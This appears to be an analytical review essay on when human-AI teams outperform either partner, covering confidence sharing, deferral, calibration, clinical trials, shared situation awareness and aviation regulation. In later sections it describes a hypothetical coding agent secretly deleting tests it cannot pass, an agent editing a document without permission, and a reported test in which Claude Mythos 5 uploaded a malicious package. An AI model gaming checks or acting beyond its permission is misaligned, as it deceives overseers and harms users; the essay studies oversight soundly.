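People can tell each other how sure they feel, even though they usually can't multiply odds in their heads. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) tested how well this works in *Optimally interacting minds*. Two people watched two brief displays, and each privately decided which one contained a target with slightly higher contrast. If they disagreed, they discussed the answer.

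When the partners' eyesight for the task was about equally good, the pair did better than its better member, even if nobody told them which answers were right. The pair did worse than the better member alone when one partner's eyesight was much worse.

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, explain this with a model of what partners tell each other. A person's impression of the target has a strength and a certain amount of random noise, and their sensitivity is higher when there is less noise. In the model, people express confidence as the strength of the impression divided by the noise, and the pair adds up the two confidences. Each partner's confidence then contains the same amount of random variation. Adding them therefore adds the two sensitivities but multiplies the random variation by √2, so

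joint sensitivity = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2

Two equally sensitive partners together reach 2/√2, or about 1.41, times the sensitivity of one. If the weaker partner has a fraction *r* of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair beats the stronger partner only when (1 + *r*)/√2 is more than 1, so *r* must exceed √2 − 1, or about 41%.

An ideal pair would never do worse than its better member. If partners could communicate the strength and the noise of their evidence separately, they could give the noisier partner less weight and reach a joint sensitivity of √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their individual sensitivities.

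| Weaker partner's sensitivity, relative to the stronger | Sharing confidence | Ideal combination |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 70% | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 41% | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 1.02 |

The pairs with very unequal partners did markedly worse than the ideal and about as badly as the confidence-sharing model predicted. The later paper reproduced the failure by secretly adding visual noise to one person's screen. Neither partner had any reason to think that person's impressions deserved less weight.

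The 41% figure comes from people looking at faint patterns, so it may not apply to code reviews or diagnoses. But the same problem can arise whenever partners tell each other how confident they are without knowing how reliable that confidence is. A person who learns where an AI system tends to fail has some of the information that the unequal pairs lacked.

#### Going with the more confident partner

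Koriat (2012) showed that partners can get some of this benefit without talking. He sorted people who had worked alone into "virtual" pairs and, for each question, chose the answer given with more confidence. *Does interaction matter?* found that such a rule is as accurate as real discussion when partners are nearly equally reliable, but less accurate when they are not. People who talk can judge how credible the other's confidence is, which a fixed rule ignores.

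Following the more confident partner also fails on questions that mislead most people. *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) reports that the more confident answer beat the better member's answers on questions that the majority got right, but did worse on questions that the majority got wrong. Koriat's explanation is that people are more confident in widely shared answers, whether or not those answers are correct. For example, many people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If they are surer than those who correctly choose Canberra, following the more confident partner when the two disagree will usually mean choosing the wrong answer.

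A person and an AI system may also use the confidence scale differently, which is a problem for the rule of taking the more confident answer. An agent that reports 95% confidence in everything will win almost every disagreement, however often it is wrong.

### Errors in common

The second row of the table on combining opinions shows that two partners gain nothing if they struggle with the same cases. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) studied this limit in *Bayesian Modeling of Human-AI Complementarity*, using pictures that both people and image-recognition programs had tried to identify. They used a statistical model to combine the answers, which accounted for both sides' confidence.

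A person and a program could do better together than two people or two programs, even when one was less accurate than the other. But the difference in accuracy had to stay within a limit, which was smaller when the person's confidence correlated more strongly with the program's. A much weaker partner can still help if it is good at the cases that are hard for the stronger one.

Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone, because they made systematically different errors. A formula combined the finished diagnoses, so the study is stronger evidence of what such groups could achieve than of what they achieve in practice, when people may defer too much to a confident partner or ignore a correct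 one.

#### Asking several AI systems

If it helps when a person and an AI system make different errors, asking several AI systems might help too. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from one, three or five AI advisers. In the main experiment, 260 people each made 50 predictions about whether someone earned over $50,000, would reoffend or would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Each adviser was a simple prediction program with 70% accuracy, and GPT-4o wrote up the program's reasons.

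On the income task, people were right 70.6% of the time with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, three advisers raised the median from 64% to 68%. Accuracy did not improve significantly on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

If the advisers' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But the researchers had trained all the programs on the same 500 cases, so the programs probably made many of the same errors. People who consult several language models may have the same problem, since the models learn from much of the same text.

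People found it harder to resist the advisers when they all agreed. The table shows what people did on the income task when their first answer conflicted with the majority of three advisers.

| Advisers | Switched when the majority was right | Kept own answer when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 90% | 21% |
| One disagreed | 46% | 60% |

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that consensus led to overreliance, but the two percentages add up to about the same total in both rows (111% and 106%), so people were about equally good at telling good advice from bad in both cases. They mainly trusted a unanimous panel more, which is reasonable if unanimous panels are right more often. The danger is that people give agreement among similar programs as much weight as agreement among independent experts.

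### Handing over cases

An AI system can decide some cases itself and pass the rest to a person, instead of combining two opinions on every case. The simplest way is to hand over every case in which the system's confidence is low, but this leaves out whether the person would do any better.

Suppose an agent is right about 60% of database changes and 60% of layout changes, while the developer is right about 80% and 50%. For 100 changes of each kind, the agent alone would get 120 right. If it was equally unsure of all of them and handed them all over, the developer would get 130 right. The best policy is to hand over only the database changes, which would get 140 right.

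In learning to defer, researchers train a system to find such a policy. David Madras and colleagues, who first analysed the approach, had the system learn from the person's past decisions as well as from the correct answers. Training penalises the system for its own mistakes on the cases it keeps and for the person's mistakes on the cases it hands over, so it learns to concentrate on the cases where it does better than the person.

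Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, note that deferral leaves each case to one partner, so it can't use both partners' evidence on the same case. They also cite a proof by De Toni and colleagues that achieving complementarity through deferral is computationally infeasible in general, though practical systems can still find good approximations. A more common difficulty is getting enough of the person's decisions to learn from. A policy trained on a developer's work from last year may also hand over the wrong changes if the developer has since become better at layouts.

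### When a calibrated score misleads

A person who keeps the final say can go wrong by trusting an AI's probability more when it is higher, even if the person is rational and the probability is well calibrated. Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez showed this in 2023, in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*.

In the invented example below, an AI system gives 100 code changes an 80% chance of being safe and another 100 a 60% chance. It is perfectly calibrated, because 80 of the first group and 60 of the second are safe. A developer also has a hunch about whether each change is safe.

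| AI's score | Developer feels comfortable | Developer feels doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70 of 75 safe (93%) | 10 of 25 safe (40%) |
| 60% | 30 of 50 safe (60%) | 30 of 50 safe (60%) |

When the developer feels doubtful, a change with the higher score is less likely to be safe. This could happen if the AI gives high scores to changes that follow a familiar pattern, while the developer doubts those changes because they know a colleague has just altered the database. The best policy would be to accept doubtful changes with a score of 60% and reject those with a score of 80%. Few people would discover this policy, because a higher confidence score is supposed to mean that a change is more likely to be safe.

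Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proposed aligning the AI's confidence with the person's, so that a higher score is never a reason for less trust, whatever the person already thinks. One way to do this is to calibrate the AI's scores separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the developer would first record how confident they felt, and the system would then report 93%, 60% or 40%, depending on the answer. Their experiments with real decisions suggested that better alignment may improve those decisions.

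Ordinary calibration is still useful despite this result, since few pairs will have a pattern as awkward as the one in the table. But a developer can't rule out such a pattern by testing the AI system alone, because it depends on how the AI's scores relate to what the person knows.

### Overruling a stronger partner

When the person has the final say, every departure from the AI's answer either fixes a mistake or creates one, so the pair beats the AI only if the person fixes more mistakes than they create. Campagner and colleagues prove that this condition is enough for complementarity when the AI is the more accurate partner and the pair never changes an answer on which both agree.

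They checked this against seven medical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column shows the number of cases in which doctors kept their own answer when the AI's was different.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Kept own answer: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 |
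| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 |

In three of the studies, doctors working with the AI did better than either the doctors or the AI alone. In all three, the doctors alone were at least as accurate as the AI. The largest gain should get the least weight because it comes from a study of only seven doctors and 12 X-rays.

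Campagner and colleagues call the other four results a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting its mistakes. But their own counts suggest that the doctors in those four studies trusted the AI too little. The doctors kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, and were wrong more than half the time when they did. A warning against relying on the AI too much would probably have made their results worse.

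### What is left as AI gets better?

As an AI system improves, a person reviewing its answers has fewer mistakes to fix and more opportunities to wrongly overrule correct ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of an AI's mistakes and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers. In 1,000 yes-or-no decisions by an AI that is right 90% of the time, the reviewer fixes 90 mistakes and creates 18. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the same reviewer fixes 18 and creates about 20, so the AI alone would be slightly more accurate than the team, even though the reviewer is as skilled as before.

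Physicians working with a language model can do worse than the model alone. In a 2024 trial that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

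Access to a good model alone evidently did little for the physicians. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial with 70 clinicians in which the AI system did more to bring the two opinions together. The clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then summarized and commented on where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for those using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%. The difference between the AI and the teams was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the clinicians improved on the AI's answers.

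*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten clinical studies, also found that a person with a language model did not always beat the model alone. All of this evidence predates the strongest current models, which would leave less for a clinician to correct in the same cases.

But written cases remove one of the clinician's main advantages, because the doctor and the model read the same text. A doctor with a real patient can notice that the patient is struggling to breathe. If the AI never receives that information, better reasoning won't replace it, but once someone passes it on, the AI may be able to use it better than the doctor can.

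#### Does conversation help?

People may also add more when they can talk with the AI than when they can only accept or reject its answer. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama-3.1-8B alone 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by 16. Both kinds of team were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone.

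People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older set of experiments in which people received the AI's advice and an explanation but could not reply. In those experiments, people did worse with the AI than without it on every question that the AI got wrong.

Conversation did better in this comparison, but the two sets of experiments used different tasks and AI systems. Some of the gain may also come from giving the model more attempts. A person can ask it to check a step or try another method, but a program could do the same. A fairer test of what the person adds would compare the pair with a model working alone that gets the same number of attempts.

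Some people were consistently better than others at working with the AI, and they were not always those who did best alone. People whose messages showed more awareness of what information the AI had or needed did better with it, but no better by themselves. However, partners had room to improve on GPT-4o's answers for 29% of the questions, and they would have less room with a stronger model.

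## Are these conditions really required?

If shared awareness, compatible models and sound self-assessment are required, a team that lacks any one of them should fall short, however good it is otherwise. Evidence that teams do better with these conditions doesn't establish this, since a single team that succeeds without one of them would refute it.

### The argument from interdependence

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), by Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues, makes the best-known case that these conditions are required. It argues that partners in a joint activity must be able to predict and redirect each other, and must maintain common ground. The partners also need what the paper calls a Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to work towards the common goal and to warn the others before giving up on it.

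Suppose a developer and a coding agent are editing the same file. If the developer can't predict which functions the agent will rewrite, their changes will conflict. If the developer can't redirect the agent, predicting the conflict doesn't help. If the two are working from different versions of the file, the agent may change the wrong code when told to fix line 40.

Klein and colleagues also saw that better AI could be harder to predict. If an agent keeps adapting to its user, the user may never learn what to expect from it.

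Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues turned this line of thought into a design method in *Coactive Design* (2014). For each step of a job, designers ask who can do it and who could help, then work out what each partner must be able to observe, predict and direct. Some dependencies are required, as when the agent can't update the database alone because only the developer has the password. Others are opportunistic, as when the agent could carry on without knowing that the build server is down, but the developer might save it an hour by telling it.

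On this account, partners need to share more when the job makes their steps more dependent on each other. In the invented example below, each handoff succeeds only if one partner correctly anticipates the other, and nobody repairs mistakes.

| Handoffs in the job | Each anticipated correctly 95% of the time | Each anticipated correctly 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
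| 20 | 36% | 82% |

Better prediction raises the chance of finishing the job by 4 percentage points when there is one handoff and by 46 when there are 20. Real partners can ask questions and undo errors, so the gain will usually be smaller. Shared understanding should therefore be needed most in work with many linked steps and mistakes that are hard to notice or reverse.

### What have experiments with AI teammates shown?

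There is little direct evidence that these conditions are required. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), in *AI-teaming*, reviewed research on human-AI teams and found that no study had quantitatively linked shared mental models to team performance. The review still lists poor team cognition among the reasons these teams often do badly, which may be right, but nobody had yet measured the link.

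Most of the studies it covers changed who was on the team. McNeese and colleagues compared all-human teams, all-AI teams and two kinds of mixed team in a simulated emergency. The mixed teams performed worst and had weaker shared mental models than the all-human teams, which fits the theory. But swapping a person for an AI agent also changes the team's skills, speed and communication, any of which could explain the result.

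Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison in *Let's Think Together!*, using teams of three that included zero, one or two AI agents. People felt their team shared less understanding when it included agents, and their mental models were less consistently similar than in all-human teams. Stating goals explicitly and talking about actions seemed to help mixed teams develop a shared understanding. Here too, the researchers varied the team's membership and then measured understanding, so the study can't show how greater understanding would have affected performance.

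Two other studies that Schmutz and colleagues describe suggest different explanations for the trouble. Musick and colleagues interviewed people who said an AI teammate had made it harder to develop shared mental models. The "AI" was a human in disguise, so at least some of the difficulty must have come from their beliefs about their partner. Dell'Acqua and colleagues replaced a human player with an AI agent in a video game, and the remaining people coordinated worse, partly because they put in less effort, which a better shared model might not fix.

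Fewer experiments have directly changed what partners know about the situation or each other. Most have already come up in connection with particular skills. The exception is *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), in which Shao Zhang and colleagues gave some participants an AI partner that could reason about what they were thinking.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Joint performance |
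|---|---|---|
| Poelitz and colleagues, puzzle | Whether the Helper saw the Worker's board | Better with the shared view |
| Carroll and colleagues, *Overcooked* | Whether the AI had trained with a model of human players | Better in three of five kitchens |
| Walsh, team decisions | Which partner had a model of the other | Mixed with one-way models, better with two-way models |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Mars landing | Whether people saw the conditions behind the advice | Final agreement with an always-correct AI about the same |
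| Zhang and colleagues, shared task | Whether the AI reasoned about its partner's thinking | No significant difference |

In the last experiment, people understood the AI better and felt that it understood them better, but the team's results didn't significantly improve. Mutual understanding can evidently increase without measurably improving a team's results, at least in a short task where people can see most of what their partner does.

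The first three results are good evidence that some kinds of shared understanding help, but none of them separates the effect of sharing from other effects. A Helper who can see the board has a picture in common with the Worker, but also has more information, and would probably give better instructions even if the Worker's picture were confused. Johnson (not the Johnson who wrote *Coactive Design*) and colleagues found that coordination training improved human-AI teams' performance under degraded conditions, especially among weak teams. The training may have worked by changing how members interacted, as the theory of interactive team cognition would predict, rather than by making their knowledge more alike.

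In the Mars and *Overcooked* experiments, teams that lacked the supposed requirement also did not reliably fail. However, these experiments used short tasks. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies with human participants and found little research on how human-agent teams improve over the long term. Shared models could matter more to a team that works together for months on a job nobody fully specified at the start.

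### Objections to the idea of situation awareness

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel questioned the concept itself in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). They argued that terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" often just rename the thing they are supposed to explain. An investigator might say that the *Royal Majesty* ran aground because its officers had lost situation awareness, and cite as evidence that the officers thought the ship was somewhere else. This describes the accident again without explaining why a loose cable went unnoticed for more than 30 hours.

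The criticism matters for any claim that awareness is necessary. If researchers infer awareness from a team's results, they can say that every successful team had enough of it and every failed team had too little, so no evidence could count against the claim.

Endsley replies in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) that awareness and performance are distinct and that researchers can measure them separately. SAGAT, for example, scores a person's answers before anyone knows how the task will end. This answers the objection for experiments that use such measures, but not for accident reports that have only the outcome as evidence.

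Team situation awareness is also defined as the awareness that members' roles require, so the claim that teams need it is true by definition. Researchers can test the claim only if they first specify what each role needs to know, and then check whether teams can do without that knowledge.

#### Compatible or shared?

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues accept that awareness matters but doubt that people need to share it. Their theory of distributed situation awareness, published in 2006, treats awareness as a property of the whole system, including its equipment. Different members hold different parts and pass them on as needed. Even when two people have the same information, their roles lead them to use it differently. When a build fails, the developer may see a missed launch while the agent sees an outdated package. These interpretations are compatible, and making them identical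 wouldn't help the team.

Endsley has objected that instruments store and display information but aren't aware of anything. Endsley's concept of shared awareness also covers only what roles have in common, so it never required a developer and an agent to see everything alike. Much of the disagreement therefore disappears once both sides name the particular facts in question. Under either theory, the developer and the agent would have inadequate awareness if they disagreed about which code the server is building. But it would be fine for only the agent to know which package is outdated, as long as it deals with the problem or tells the developer when it matters.

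The remaining difference is practical. A designer who follows Endsley would start by finding out what both partners need to know and displaying it to both. One who follows Stanton and colleagues would focus more on whether information reaches whoever needs it in time. On the *Royal Majesty*, the receiver displayed the crucial information but the officers never noticed it, so both designers would have found the fault.

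### Would a tool avoid the problem?

Shneiderman's objection to the word "teammate" also bears on what people and AI systems need to know. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that designers can combine a high level of automation with a high level of human control. For example, a digital camera can set the focus and exposure without a model of what the photographer believes, while the photographer sees a preview and decides when to take the picture.

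Shneiderman has long argued that people should be able to understand, predict and control their software. That covers much of what Klein and colleagues want, but it doesn't require the software to predict people. A camera, for example, only has to be predictable to the photographer.

The pilots' organizations ECA and IFALPA take a similar position in *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), which states that AI must support pilots without replacing them and that humans must keep full control and accountability. Schmutz and colleagues, who study AI teammates, concede that many of the "team members" in experiments are really tools. Those experiments may therefore provide little evidence about systems that plan and act for themselves.

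But calling a coding agent a tool doesn't make its work less interdependent. An agent that mistakes a question about slide 2 for an instruction to edit it will still change the document without permission. Shneiderman's more useful point is that designers can choose how interdependent the work is. If the agent works on a separate copy of the project and submits one finished change for review, the developer no longer has to predict every edit, but still has to know what they asked for and be able to judge the result.

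### Sharing a picture but losing control

In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that shared awareness is necessary but no longer enough. They are concerned about agents that revise their plans as they go, produce explanations that are hard to verify, and may behave differently after an update. A person can agree with such an agent about the state of the work without knowing how its way of working has changed. They call this "oversight decoupling".

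In a hypothetical project, a developer and an agent both know that 40 of 50 pages are finished and that every test passes. After a run of failures, the agent has started deleting tests it can't satisfy. The two have the same view of progress, but the developer has lost control over how the agent achieves it.

Lou and colleagues also question whether more interaction will realign partners. If an agent learns from a person's reactions, and its earlier output shaped those reactions, each round may reinforce the same mistake. They recommend requiring the agent to get fresh permission at certain points, for example before it extends a plan beyond the original task, hands work to an outside system or commits resources irreversibly.

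One could reply that the developer's awareness was never complete. Endsley's account includes awareness of the agent as well as the task, and a developer who doesn't know that the agent is deleting tests lacks awareness of the agent. So the argument is strongest against the narrower idea that agreeing on the state of the task is enough. It also comes from a conceptual commentary without new data, which doesn't test whether shared awareness is necessary. But the point about authority still holds, because even a developer who knew exactly what the agent was doing would need some means of stopping it.

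### When can checking replace understanding?

In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed how far a person and an AI system can get when a computer can check the result. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take about 197 days.

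The Lean and Mathlib communities explained in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People could accept the proof without predicting Claude's next step or following its reasoning. Claude's confidence didn't matter either, because the checker accepts a step only if it is valid.

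This case is a clear counterexample to the claim that people can rely on an AI partner's work only if they share its understanding. It is weaker evidence about what it takes to find such a proof. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Common ground may well have been important in the early stages, even if the work later went beyond it.

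People also still had to agree on what the computer was checking. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person must confirm that the statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. If its definitions were wrong, a valid proof would establish something else. Checking the proof with Lean therefore reduced what people needed to understand from 17 million lines to a short statement, its definitions and the rules of the checker, which many mathematicians can inspect.

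#### Where checks fall short

Few jobs have a goal that anyone can state so exactly. Even if a computer had verified every line of the infinite scroll, the developer who asked for pagination would still have had the wrong feature. If the agent had also written the tests, they would probably have repeated its misunderstanding, since it would have tested for what it thought the developer wanted.

Checks can also be incomplete. Tests passed despite the hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, and despite an agent having sent its work to the wrong place. An ordinary test tries only some cases, whereas the proof checker examined every step of the argument. The less a check covers, the more a person has to know about the work to look for faults in the rest of it.

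In some cases, checking the result also comes too late. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the example of an AI system that can lower an aircraft's landing gear. The crew needs to know before it does so, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft performs. Checking afterwards would be little help to a pilot already surprised by the change. A review also came too late for the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded during a test, since outside machines had installed it before anyone could review the run.

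These cases fit the theory of interdependence. A mathematician can wait for a finished proof, reject it and lose only time. A pilot has to act while the system is acting, so each must be able to predict roughly what the other is about to do.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, EASA wants evidence about the tool itself, in proportion to the risk.

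### What do regulators ask for?

EASA has come closer than most regulators to formally requiring shared awareness. Its March 2024 concept paper, which it described as a basis for later rules, separates teamwork into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the AI system helps a person reach their own goal under a fixed division of tasks, which EASA states doesn't imply a shared vision. In collaboration, the person and the system work jointly and can change the division of tasks as they go, which requires them to share situation awareness.

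For collaboration, the paper asks applicants to design a system "with the ability to enable and support a shared situation awareness". The system should also build its own "situation representation", a term EASA chose to avoid personifying AI. The paper thus asks for more sharing as interdependence grows, much as Johnson and colleagues would recommend.

Asking applicants to ensure that the shared awareness reflects the user's, and that the system can modify its own picture when the user asks, could cause trouble. If a navigation system on the *Royal Majesty* had revised its position to match the officers' belief, it would have removed the disagreement that could have saved the ship. Another objective, that the system recognize when a strategy is poor and argue for a better one, partly guards against this. A safer rule would let the user correct the system but have it keep showing the conflicting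 evidence.

The formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, followed in November 2025. EASA presents it as detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary by the drone-regulation site 120magl, reports that under DS.AI.170, the specification on human-centred design, AI systems should support shared human-AI situational awareness. It also reports that the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, so the rules wouldn't yet cover some of the cases where a false shared understanding of the situation would be most dangerous.

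None of this is binding yet. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is to adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

Article 14 of the AI Act is closer to Shneiderman's approach. It requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), and override or stop the system. The article covers the person's model of the AI system and part of the person's self-assessment, but it doesn't require the system to model the person or share an understanding of the situation with them.

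These obligations, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, have also been delayed. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards as a reason for further measures. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives 2 December 2027 as the final date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring.

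In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third version of its concept paper that covers "advanced automation", in which the human may be elsewhere or absent during aircraft operations. When nobody is there, a system can't maintain a shared picture with its user from moment to moment, so any shared understanding has to be built into the limits that people set beforehand, the checks that run without them and the conditions under which the system must call someone back.
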